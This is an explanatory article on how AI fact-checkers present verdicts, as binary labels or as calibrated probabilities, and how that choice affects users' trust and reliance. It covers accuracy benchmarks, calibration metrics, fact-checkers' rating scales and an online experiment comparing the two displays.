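# Binary verdicts and graded probability indicators in AI fact-checking: how users calibrate their trust

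## What does an AI fact-checker report, and what is calibrated trust in it?

An AI fact-checker is a program that looks for evidence about a factual claim and reports whether the claim is true. Some serve journalists, who review the result before publishing anything. Others answer the public directly, in a chatbot or beneath a social media post. The tool's designers can choose how to show its verdict. A binary verdict is either true or false, while a graded indicator has more than two levels and can be shown as a percentage, a phrase such as "low confidence" or a coloured dial.

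The choice between a binary verdict and a percentage matters because the verdicts are sometimes wrong. A reader who accepts every verdict also accepts the tool's mistakes, but ignoring them all would mean losing its corrections. A percentage might help readers tell which verdicts are more reliable, but it might also just look scientific and make them trust all the verdicts more.

### From a post to a verdict

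Take an invented post from an invented town: "So they've shut Eastmere library for good. Forty years I've been going there. Disgraceful."

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) describes the steps a system would take to reach a verdict on this post. The first is claim detection, which means finding something in the post that the system can check. "Disgraceful" is an opinion, and no public record covers one person's forty years of visits, so the claim left to check is that the library has closed permanently.

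The system then retrieves evidence. Suppose the search returns a local news story headlined "Eastmere library closes its doors", a council notice about roof repairs and a spring reopening, and the minutes of the meeting that approved the repair money. One item seems to support the claim and two go against it. Most systems treat the source they search, such as Wikipedia or a search engine's results, as trustworthy, so "true" means "agrees with what the search found". If the council has since dropped its repair plan without updating the notice, the verdict will be wrong even though the system processed the notice correctly. Guo and colleagues often prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" for this reason.

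The system then compares the claim with the evidence to predict a verdict, and it produces a justification, here perhaps a sentence about the roof. A justification can be readable and plausible without being faithful, the survey's term for reflecting how the model reached its answer.

Suppose the system estimates a 22% chance that the library claim is true. It can report this estimate to the reader in quite different forms.

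| Format | What appears under the post | How the designers got there from 22% |
|---|---|---|
| Binary verdict | "False" | Any score below 50% becomes "False" |
| Confidence label | "False (medium confidence)" | They attached words to ranges of scores |
| Probability indicator | "22% likely to be true" | They show the score itself |
| Unsure verdict | "Not enough evidence to decide" | The tool commits itself only at 80% or more, and "false" has 78% |

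Human fact-checkers often use a truth scale instead, with steps such as "half true", which grades how much of a claim is right. The 22% is the estimated chance that the whole claim is right, and users can take it literally only if about 22% of claims with that score turn out to be true.

### How often the verdicts are right

An AI fact-checker's accuracy depends a good deal on the claims people submit. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes one of the more realistic tests of late 2026. Its system, RealTiCheck, uses large language models and web search to decide whether the available evidence supports a claim. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on standard benchmark datasets. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of claims given a label that deserved it) with recall (the share of claims deserving a label that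 received it). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, with rare labels counting as much as common ones.

Researchers seldom test these tools on the day's news that fact-checkers have to deal with. So Arya and colleagues hired seven professionals for six days to check 174 claims that were less than 24 hours old, and compared RealTiCheck's verdicts with theirs. On claims where the professionals all agreed, the system's F1 for the "supported" label was 0.87.

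The same test shows how much a binary verdict can depend on a setting the reader never sees. RealTiCheck labels a claim "supported" when the share of evidence supporting it reaches a threshold set by the operator. At a threshold of 75%, the "supported" label had a precision of 0.88, which suits a newsroom that is especially anxious to avoid endorsing false claims. A threshold of 25% gave a better balance between precision and recall, with an F1 of 0.83. One of the three pieces of evidence on the library post supports the claim, so under a rule of this kind the same evidence would make it "supported" at the lower threshold and "unsupported" at the higher one.

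Performance also varies widely between subjects. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, ran one system on several datasets and got a macro-F1 of 0.70 on biomedical claims written by experts, but only 0.31 on climate claims from social media. Much of the error came from the search, since accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points across models when the researchers replaced the retrieved evidence with evidence picked by human annotators. The system came from a competition that allowed only open models, modest hardware and a minute per claim, so stronger systems exist and the absolute scores are on the low side. The gap between subjects still matters for users' trust, because a tool's good record on medical claims may not justify relying on it for climate claims.

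Older results need more careful interpretation. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models that are now well behind the best available. The models assessed claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on its six-step truth scale. Standard models working from memory scored an F1 of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. With summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best reached 0.90, but those summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, so the higher score largely measures whether a model can find an existing answer and repeat it.

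That is still useful, since a lot of fact-checking consists of recognising an old falsehood in a new form. Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, makes this point in *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026), an enthusiastic account of his latest one. He left an AI agent running overnight on 82 photos from X and judged the results to be better than almost any human checker could produce. This is his opinion of his own tool, he gives no count of errors, and he adds that the output needs human validation.

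Unsure verdicts make a fact-checker's accuracy harder to state, because they can also be wrong. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same prepared evidence on 300 claims and let them answer "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence". A small model was right on 186 claims, while a model three times its size from the same family was right on only 156. The larger models declined to decide far more often, and they were no more accurate when they did decide. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence, so that declining was the sensible answer, the systems still reached a decision on 7% to 14% of the claims.

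### Trust, reliance and calibration

Engineers faced the problem of partly reliable machines in cockpits, ships and factories long before chatbots. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, or relying too much on automation, from disuse, or neglecting automation that could help. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

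Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help you reach a goal when you are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which trust influences but does not determine. An operator may trust a machine but not have time to switch it on. Trust and reliance can also differ among readers of fact-checks. One reader may say in a survey that she trusts the tool, yet still believe that Eastmere library has gone for good after the tool labels that claim "False". Another may delete his repost as soon as the label appears under it, even though he says he distrusts AI.

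Reliance on a fact-checker means following its verdict in one's own judgement or action. Overreliance is following a wrong verdict, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Someone who accepts every verdict from an accurate tool will rarely go wrong, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, classes this as mere compliance rather than appropriate reliance. Appropriate reliance requires some ability to tell good advice from bad and to act on that distinction.

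Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the tool can do. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below. They add that trust should also change as the tool's capability varies between functions and over time. Matching trust to the tool's average accuracy doesn't help a reader unless she also knows which verdicts to doubt. Suppose a tool is right on 75 posts out of 100, and a reader follows 75% of its verdicts, picked at random. On average, she follows about 56 of the 75 right verdicts and rejects about 6 of the 25 wrong ones, which leaves her with the right answer on about 62 posts. She would have got 75 right by following every verdict.

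Now suppose that the same tool comes with two displays, A and B, and that readers behave as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Reader follows the verdict | Reader does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict right (75 posts) | A: 60, B: 72 | Underreliance. A: 15, B: 3 |
| Verdict wrong (25 posts) | Overreliance. A: 10, B: 22 | A: 15, B: 3 |

Readers trust display B more than display A, but their trust in it is less well calibrated. They follow display B on 94 posts out of 100 and display A on 70, and they would probably rate B higher in a questionnaire. With display A, they follow 80% of the right verdicts and 40% of the wrong ones, so they have some sense of when to hold back. With display B, they follow 96% of the right verdicts and 88% of the wrong ones, so they have almost no sense of when to hold back. They end up with the right answer on 75 posts with either display.

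A milder version appears in real data from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which AI advice was right in 75% of trials. People followed correct advice 67.8% of the time under one display and 77.4% under a richer one, but they also overrode wrong advice less often, with the rate falling from 43.8% to 35.4%. The richer display made people follow the advice more often but hardly improved their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

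Because the AI was right so often, the extra compliance still produced more correct decisions overall, about 67 in 100 instead of 62. But if people kept following and overriding the AI at the same rates, the richer display would lead to fewer correct decisions once the AI was right less than about 47% of the time. A fact-checker whose accuracy varies by subject could fall below that level on some subjects without any change in what the reader sees.

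### What the experiments measure

*More Than Just Warnings* (Tang, Rohles and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment that used a typical set of measures. Each of 537 participants read one health post and rated it from −10 (certainly false) to +10 (certainly true). They then saw an AI assistant's verdict with a short explanation and rated the post again. The difference between the two ratings is the change in perceived veracity, meaning how true the user believes the claim to be. Afterwards, participants rated five statements on seven-point scales, covering how informative and useful the assistant was, whether they trusted its information and its ability to help, and whether they would use it often. These five ratings make up perceived system quality.

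None of this can show whether trust was calibrated in that experiment, because the assistant always leaned towards the scientific consensus. Everyone who moved towards the verdict also moved towards the truth, so the bottom row of the table above stayed empty. The design works well for finding out whether people change their minds and whether they like the tool. Rating scales are also limited because a high trust score can't be interpreted without knowing how reliable the tool is. They could help test calibration if researchers varied that reliability and checked whether the ratings changed with it.

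Belief ratings are also hard to compare across formats. Suppose a reader starts at +4 on the library post. If the tool reports "22% likely to be true" and she fully accepts it, she should move to about −5.6 on the scale. If it reports "False", full acceptance would take her to −10. A smaller shift under the percentage may therefore mean that she followed it exactly. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a common measure of reliance called the "weight of advice", which is how far people move from their first answer towards the advice. This works well when the advice is a number, but with a binary verdict, researchers have to decide what number "False" stands for.

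Discernment, the difference between a user's belief in true claims and belief in false ones, is a stricter test than belief in false claims alone. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend judging interventions by how well people tell true from false content. Suppose readers rate true posts at +5 on average and false posts at +3. A label that lowers every rating by three points leaves them at +2 and 0. The label would look successful in a study of false posts alone, but discernment is still 2. Readers have only become more suspicious of all posts. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, formalises this distinction. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* uses it to measure the ability to tell real news from fake separately from a general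 tendency to answer "real" or "fake".

Discernment is not a measure of calibration, because a tool that is usually right will raise the discernment even of people who follow it blindly. To measure calibration, researchers have to separate the claims on which the verdict was right from those on which it was wrong. They have to do the same when they measure sharing intention by asking how likely someone is to pass a post on. Sharing intention is also a less direct measure of belief, since someone might share the library post to ask the neighbours whether it is true.

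The most direct method is to record a user's answer before and after the verdict and look at the cases where the first answer and the verdict disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts these cases into four outcomes. A user who was right at first can keep their answer or switch to the wrong verdict, and a user who was wrong can switch to the correct verdict or keep their answer. Switching to a wrong verdict is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance. When the user and tool agree from the start, there is no switch to record, so this method can't show whether the verdict influenced the user.

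Any of these counts requires a tool that makes mistakes during the experiment, preferably about as often as it would in use. A test of graded indicators needs both weak and strong scores, so that researchers can check whether people follow a 95% score more readily than a 60% score. Readers who see "False" without a score can distinguish one verdict from another only by the accompanying explanation and what they already know about the subject.

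## What does a probability say that a true/false label does not?

Suppose the tool shows a dial under the Eastmere library post, and the needle points to the middle. That could mean the claim is partly true, perhaps because the council has permanently closed the reading room but kept the children's library open. It could mean the evidence conflicts, with a newspaper reporting a closure and the council announcing a reopening, in which case the reader should ask which source is more likely to know. Or it could mean the tool found too little evidence, such as only a photograph of a locked door, in which case the reader would do best to wait or ring the library.

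### "Half true" and "50% likely to be true"

"Half true" describes a claim, whereas "50% likely to be true" describes a tool's uncertainty about a claim that may turn out to be entirely right or entirely wrong. A fact-checker can be certain that a claim is half true. In an example reproduced in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), PolitiFact gave that rating in 2022 to US senator Bernie Sanders's statement that the United States spends almost three times as much per person on health care as the UK, and 50% more than France. PolitiFact had concluded that the statement was half true, rather than hesitating between "true" and "false".

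New evidence also affects a 50% probability and a "half true" rating differently. If a tool gives the library claim a 50% chance of being true and the council then publishes an opening date, the probability should drop towards zero. A well-researched "half true" should change little, because it already reflects which parts of the claim are right and wrong.

A single dial can hide the difference between confidence that a claim is half true and uncertainty about whether it is true or false. Suppose "false" is 0, "half true" is 50 and "true" is 100. A tool that gives "half true" a 100% probability has an average score of 50, and so does a tool that gives "true" and "false" a 50% probability each.

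Disagreement between sources is also different from uncertainty about the claim. A council notice from yesterday can contradict a newspaper story from last year without leaving much doubt about whether a library is open. Three websites may agree only because they copied the same rumour, in which case a fact-checking tool should still report considerable uncertainty.

Researchers sometimes use a percentage to show how true an item is, rather than how likely it is to be true. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) showed 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists news items with a simulated AI "truthfulness rating" from 0 to 100%. Items between 25% and 75% were "rather fake" or "rather true", and they contained some false or misleading content. A rating of 60% therefore meant that an article was mostly sound but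 had some problems. A probability indicator could look identical, but 60% would mean that four in ten such claims turn out not to be true.

### From two labels to six

Fact-checkers' label sets mix these meanings. PolitiFact's six ratings are "true", "mostly true", "half true", "mostly false", "false" and "pants on fire". *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) quotes the definition of "half true" as a statement that is partly accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context. A claim can therefore get this rating even if it contains no false numbers. PolitiFact uses "pants on fire" for statements that are both inaccurate and ridiculous, so that rating does not mark a greater degree of falsity than "false".

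Snopes, one of the oldest fact-checking sites, labels partly right claims "mixture", but it also uses "unproven" and "outdated". Gossip Cop, which checks celebrity stories, has an even more mixed set of labels. The list in *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification* (2021) includes "truth and fiction", "disputed" and "unproven", which correspond fairly closely to partial truth, conflicting evidence and lack of knowledge.

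AI researchers use labels like these in their datasets or define their own. LIAR, a collection of short political statements, keeps PolitiFact's six ratings. FEVER, a set of claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia, has three labels. Pavlíček and colleagues used four labels in their test.

| Number of labels | Example | What the middle labels describe |
|---|---|---|
| Two | True, false | There are none |
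| Three | FEVER: supported, refuted, not enough information | Missing evidence |
| Four | Pavlíček and colleagues: the same three, plus conflicting evidence | Missing evidence, or evidence that disagrees |
| Six | PolitiFact and LIAR: "true" to "pants on fire" | How much of the claim is right |

A system trained on the six-label set can report that a claim is partly true, which a system trained on the three-label set can't. But the six-label set isn't simply a finer version of the three-label set, because it has no label for finding no evidence.

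Researchers who reduce ratings to two labels disagree about whether "half true" counts as true or false. *DeClarE* (2018), a system for assessing claims with evidence from the web, counted it as true. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023), a study of which false statements American fact-checkers choose to check, counted it as false. The Sanders claim would be true under the first rule and false under the second. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) instead numbers PolitiFact's ratings from 0 to 5 in order of credibility. These numbers work as a ranking, but dividing them by five to get percentages, such as 60% for "half true" and 20% for "false", would not produce probabilities.

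### What fact-checkers think of their own verdicts

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professional fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents. Two of them, both from Poland, saw clear advantages in one-word verdicts, which people grasp at once. One, who directs a fact-checking organisation, also complained that such labels "make reality much simpler than it is".

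Some organisations, including Full Fact in Britain and Pagella Politica in Italy, instead publish verdicts of a sentence or more, which can specify the part of a claim that is wrong. The Polish director wanted readers to remember something like "this claim is against most recent reports" rather than just "false", but worried that writers could use loaded verbs to manipulate readers' emotions. The interviewees also knew that some readers will remember only "true" or "false", however long the explanation.

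The fact-checkers found partly true claims harder to check and explain than plainly false ones. A checker can show how they know a claim is false, but for a misleading claim they have to supply the missing information and explain why the claim doesn't prove what it seems to prove. They disagreed about whether to publish checks of unproven claims. Some had abandoned such checks for lack of information, while another thought them worth publishing because readers may learn that a popular belief isn't supported by good data.

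Interviewees were less positive about percentages. Several didn't know how AI tools arrived at their confidence scores. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" the Polish director asked. The other Polish interviewee said that a bare 70% would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome "I'm only 70% sure because...", followed by a reason such as a doubtful source. A fact-checker in India was more positive. When he was about half sure that an image was AI-generated, a detection tool's high score made him more confident. Ten interviews can't show how common any of these views is, and these are people whose job is to open the sources. But the objection to a bare number is fair, because a score of 70% could reflect one unreliable source or two good sources that disagree, and a checker would follow up differently in each case.

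*Beyond Binary Classification* (La Barbera, Milanese and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Milano-Bicocca, proposes dropping true/false labels altogether. It argues that documents often mix accurate and misleading statements, that some facts change with time or need interpretation, and that a label such as "fake" also assigns blame and justifies intervention. It also criticizes probabilities, which it considers hard to calibrate, to compare and to match with what users expect. It instead proposes a list of documents ranked by relevance, credibility and correctness, so that people can compare the evidence as a fact-checker would.

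The argument is strong for documents and for claims such as Sanders's, but weaker for the library, which will either reopen or not. A neighbour who wants to know whether to renew her card may not find a reading list helpful. Ranking also requires a judgement about which documents are correct, so the uncertainty moves from the verdict to the order of the list. The paper is a position paper and reports no test with readers.

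It does mention another approach, in which a system splits a complex claim into small factual units and estimates a probability for each. The Sanders claim would become one claim about Britain and one about France. This replaces some degrees of truth with ordinary probabilities, but it can't deal with a claim that is accurate in every part and misleads by omission.

### How well fact-checkers agree in the middle

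A middle rating is imprecise because trained professionals agree poorly on which claims deserve one. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker, which awards from one to four "Pinocchios". The two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on claims rated "half true" or "mostly false".

An early draft of that study drew attention by reporting that 14 of some 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings". Poynter (2017), the American journalism institute, checked the underlying comparison and found no opposite ratings. The draft had split each five-step scale in two, which put PolitiFact's "mostly false" and the Post's "two Pinocchios" on opposite sides even though they are adjacent ratings. A binary verdict can likewise turn a small disagreement about a claim near its threshold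 into opposite labels.

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the same two organisations on statements Donald Trump made as president. Their severity ratings had a correlation of 0.45, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The two agreed almost perfectly on claims PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", but for its "half true" claims the number of the Post's Pinocchios looked random. Trump's statement that he had won awards for environmental protection got four Pinocchios from the Post and "half true" from PolitiFact. Both organisations knew he had once received a personal award for donating land in New York State after failing to build a golf course on it, but they differed over how much credit to give him for it.

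The correlation probably understates the agreement, because the Post's database contained only statements that deserved two Pinocchios or more, and a narrow range of ratings tends to lower a correlation. The absence of more accurate statements also makes it hard to measure agreement about what is true. Markowitz and colleagues therefore looked up 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated "true" or "mostly true", and found only one of them in the Post's database of falsehoods.

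Results were similar in the largest comparison, *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023). It matched 749 claims checked by Snopes with claims checked by PolitiFact, and 69.6% of the pairs had identical ratings. The researchers read the other 228 pairs and found only one with contradictory verdicts. They attributed 98 of the differences to the different label sets, 59 to a difference of focus and 57 to claims that weren't quite the same. For example, Snopes rated a story about members of Congress voting themselves a 21% pay rise "false", while PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because the members' office budgets had gone up.

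So two careful organisations will nearly always agree on whether something is wrong with a claim, but they will quite often differ by a grade on how wrong it is. This makes it hard for a machine to predict "half true", because newsrooms apply the label differently. It also affects probability indicators, because "22% likely to be true" has a definite meaning only when somebody has decided what counts as true. The figure would include the chance that the claim is half true under DeClarE's rule, but not under the opposite rule.

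### When a score is calibrated

Once there is a rule for what counts as true, the definition is short. Write s for the score a tool gives a claim, and let y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it isn't. The scores are calibrated if

P(y = 1 | s) = s

for every score the tool uses. In words, of all the claims that get 70%, 70% are true. The definition applies to groups of claims. A single claim that scored 70% and turned out false shows nothing about calibration.

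Researchers usually measure a tool's miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the scores into bins, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of claims that were true, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of claims. Suppose a tool gives 40 claims a score of 90% and 30 of them (75%) are true, and gives another 60 claims a score of 60% and 36 of them (60%) are true. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the error is (0.4 × 15) + (0.6 × 0), or 6 points.

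A low calibration error doesn't make the scores useful. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training language models to estimate their confidence, points out that a model can look well calibrated by giving its average accuracy as the score for every answer. For example, a tool might flag 100 posts as false, of which 50 have a 95% chance of being false and 50 have a 55% chance. If it showed "75% likely to be false" on all of them, it would be perfectly calibrated, because on average 75 of the 100 would be false, but readers couldn't tell which flags to doubt.

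The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, captures both properties. It is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (s − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. For the library claim, a score of 22% brings a penalty of 0.22², or about 0.05, if the claim proves false, and 0.78², or about 0.61, if it proves true. For the 100 flagged posts, the flat 75% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and separate scores of 95% and 55% lower it to 0.1475. Both sets of scores are calibrated, so the whole improvement comes from distinguishing the more reliable flags from the less reliable ones.

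The Brier score also rewards a tool for reporting its actual estimate. If the true chance is p and the tool reports s, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (s − p)², which is smallest when s equals p. A tool that correctly estimates 22% but rounds it down to 0%, a firm "false", raises its expected penalty from 0.17 to 0.22.

### Where the scores come from

A conventional classifier, a program trained to sort inputs into fixed categories, gives each label a number and scales the numbers to add up to one. These numbers look like probabilities, but they are not guaranteed to match how often the labels are correct. A language model similarly assigns a probability to each possible next word when it generates text, so designers can ask it whether a claim is true and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False".

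They can also ask the model how confident it is. This is the easiest method and the only one of these that needs only a single written answer, though *ConfTuner* (2025) notes that developers don't explicitly train language models to state their confidence. Its method penalises the model during training with a version of the Brier score, so that it learns to write "67%" when its chance of being right is about two in three.

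Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and count its answers. If 16 out of 20 answers are "false", the score for "false" is 80%. This score measures how consistent the answers are. They can be consistent and still wrong, because a model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it all 20 times.

Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, combined the probability of the verdict word with a test of the model's reasoning. They had the model explain each claim twice, first assuming it was true and then assuming it was false, and used a second model to check whether the explanations contradicted each other. If a model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, both explanations will mention Canberra. On a set of scientific claims, the stated confidence of Google's Gemini 2.5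 Pro had a calibration error of 23.5 points, which the combined score reduced to 12.9. The models were tested without looking anything up, and better ones have since replaced them. Still, with an average error of about 13 points, a displayed 70% could correspond to a true probability nearer 57% or 83%.

Stated confidence tends to be too high, and it also varies too little. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had three small open models solve mathematical problems and state how sure they were. Fewer than 5% of the responses came with a confidence below 50%, and confidence was high even for wrong answers. The researchers then trained one model with a reward based on the Brier score. Its calibration error fell, but it got no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its success rate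 was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. This happened because the model almost never gave a low number, so the reward had few low-confidence answers to reinforce. Showing the model examples from across the whole confidence range before this training improved results under all five training methods tested.

Fact-checking itself has produced better figures. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 95 claims, each with an agreed answer of true or false. With web search, the model was right on 93 of them. Its calibration error was low, at about 1 point, and its Brier score was 0.0213. On the Brier measure, though, the model's individual confidence scores added no information beyond its overall accuracy. A tool that attached the same 97.9% confidence to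 every one of those verdicts would have had a marginally better score of 0.0206. With only two errors, the test could hardly have shown otherwise, and a set of harder claims would be needed to find out whether such a model's confidence scores can identify its weak verdicts.

Yang also built a version that could answer "uncertain", which the Brier score treats as 50%. It gave that answer on six claims, three true and three false. Five of the six rested on ordinary web pages, news or forums, where it is sensible to hesitate. But the search version made only two mistakes in all, so "uncertain" must have replaced at least four correct verdicts. *CALIBER*'s distinction applies here too, because the value of an "uncertain" answer depends on whether it replaces a wrong verdict.

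*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) studied whether people can spot errors in a model's answers. The researchers rewrote the model's least confident answers so that they sounded uncertain. They tried three measures of confidence, including the confidence the model stated and the probability it assigned to "True". They concluded that the method was not useful because a model's confidence often doesn't indicate when it is wrong.

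### Guessing is not the same as miscalibration

Leading models now differ widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, so it measures how often a model answers when it doesn't have the right answer. At the start of November 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose predecessor had a rate of 92% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). When the company launched the benchmark a year earlier, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

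A fact-checker built on a model that seldom guesses will probably give more unsure verdicts and fewer wrong ones. But the hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration. A model that answered every question and marked its guesses "20% sure" would have the worst possible hallucination rate, yet it would be perfectly calibrated if 20% of those guesses were right. Another model might decline nearly every question it didn't know the answer to, but claim 99% confidence in answers that are right 90% of the time. The rate also leaves out the questions a model got right, so a model that answers 60% correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50% is wrong on 20% of all questions. And the benchmark tests what a model remembers, whereas most fact-checkers can search.

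### The same flag on two different feeds

A score that was calibrated last month can be badly wrong on another set of posts. Suppose a checker flags 80% of false posts and 20% of true ones. If half of 1,000 posts are false, it flags 400 false posts and 100 true ones, so a flagged post has an 80% chance of being false.

If the same checker reviews 1,000 posts, 100 of them false, it flags 80 of the false posts and 180 of the 900 true ones. Only 80 of the 260 flagged posts, or 31%, are false. The checker's error rates haven't changed, and a flag still triples the chance that a post is false, from 10% to 31%. But the label "False" would now be wrong on more than two-thirds of the flagged posts.

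A false post is four times as likely as a true one to be flagged (80% against 20%), so a flag multiplies the odds that the post is false by four. Odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, and odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, or 31%.

A binary verdict doesn't show this, but a probability indicator can take it into account if the designers know roughly how common false posts are where people will use the tool. Fact-checkers' archives are a poor guide to that, because fact-checkers seek out dubious claims. Lee and colleagues found that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles ended in "true" or "mostly true", compared with 29% at Snopes. If designers calibrated a tool on PolitiFact's archive and then used it on everything people post in Eastmere, it would very likely label far too many posts false and attach high percentages to those labels.

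### What a reader loses without the score

In the earlier example, a tool flagged 100 posts as false, of which 50 have a 95% chance of being false and 50 have a 55% chance. The editor of a neighbourhood newsletter is deciding which to share. She rates the harm of sharing a false post at 3, for the embarrassment and corrections, and the harm of withholding a true one at 7, because people need the news. If a post has a chance p of being false, the expected harm is 3p from sharing it and 7(1 − p) from withholding it. Withholding therefore has the lower expected harm when p is above 70%.

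| Posts | Expected cost of withholding them | Expected cost of sharing them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 posts at 95% | 17.5 | 142.5 |
| 50 posts at 55% | 157.5 | 82.5 |
| All 100 | 175 | 225 |

With a binary verdict, she knows only that 75% of the flags are right. That is above her threshold, so she withholds every flagged post, for an expected loss of 175. If she sees the scores, she withholds the posts at 95% and shares the ones at 55%, for an expected loss of 17.5 + 82.5 = 100.

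Graded scores help only when the reader's threshold for withholding a post lies between the scores, here between 55% and 95%. If sharing a false post and withholding a true one are equally harmful, her threshold is 50%. Both groups of posts are above it, so she withholds everything with or without the scores. If withholding a true post were so harmful that her threshold was 97%, she would share everything in either case.

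A binary verdict could also give her the whole benefit if the designers knew how bad each kind of mistake would be for her. They could set the tool to flag only posts with more than a 70% chance of being false, and she would withhold the right 50 posts without seeing a number. But designers can't choose one cut-off that suits the newsletter, a cautious newsroom and a neighbour who is merely curious, whereas a percentage lets each reader choose their own.

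All of this assumes that the scores are calibrated. Suppose 80% of the posts marked 55% are false. The newsletter's editor trusts the score and shares them, for an expected loss of 120, whereas withholding them would have reduced the loss to 70. Including the other posts, her total is 137.5, compared with 87.5 for a reader who saw only "False" on all 100 posts and withheld them all.

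## What happened when users saw either a binary verdict or a probability?

The newsletter editor gained from the scores only because she acted on them. Real readers may treat "60%" and "95%" as two ways of writing "true", or they may prefer a tool that shows percentages but ignore the numbers when deciding what to believe. The most direct evidence comes from the experiment by Tang and colleagues, in which some people saw a binary verdict on a health post and others a probability. The researchers preregistered the experiment, putting their questions and planned analyses on record before they collected the data.

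### Six posts and two displays

The researchers recruited participants living in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read one of six posts that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT in the style of a health and lifestyle network. The researchers classed three of the posts' claims as false: that milk relieves ulcer pain, that chocolate causes acne and that eggs can harm the heart. They classed the other three as true: that screens do no lasting damage to the eyes, that most people don't need dietary supplements and that gut bacteria affect mental health. The false posts sounded scientific. The one about milk credited an invented substance called "Lactobiosealine", and the one about eggs cited an "Institute of Organic Health and Naturopathic Science".

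After rating the post from −10 to +10, participants saw the verdict of an "AI assistant". No such system existed, and the researchers had decided in advance whether each verdict would favor true or false. The binary version showed the word "true" or "false" with the sentence "The system predicts that the claim in this post is [true/false]." The probability version showed a pie chart with the text "The system predicts a [X]% probability that the claim in this post is true", and gave the remaining percentage as the probability "that it is false". X was a random number from 60 to 95 for the true posts and from 5 to 40 for the false ones.

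Each verdict came with one of two types of short explanation. Content-based explanations covered whether the post's claims matched scientific databases and whether its style and emotional tone resembled misinformation. Context-based explanations covered the source's reputation, the account's past behaviour, and the post's views, likes and shares, but not its text. The two displays and two types of explanation gave four groups of roughly 134 people each. Everyone then rated the post again and scored the assistant on the five seven-point scales for informativeness, usefulness, trust, competence and intention to use.

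### Slightly better ratings and similar changes in belief

People generally moved their ratings towards the verdict, by an average of 3.4 points towards "false" on false posts and 1.8 points towards "true" on true posts. Tang and colleagues report that 56% of people went from the "true" half of the scale to the "false" half when the verdict was false, while 13% went the other way when it was true. This is probably because most people had believed the posts to begin with.

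The table below compares the two displays. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the displays had the same effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below .05. The last column estimates how often a randomly chosen person who saw the percentage would score higher than a randomly chosen person who saw the binary verdict, so 50% means no difference. These estimates are rough conversions of the published test statistics and assume groups of equal size.

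| Outcome | p-value | How often the person who saw the percentage scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | .023 | 56% |
| Intention to use | .042 | 55% |
| Trust in the assistant's information | .062 | 55% |
| Usefulness | .163 | 53% |
| Competence | .328 | 52% |
| Opinion change towards the verdict | .145 | 46% |

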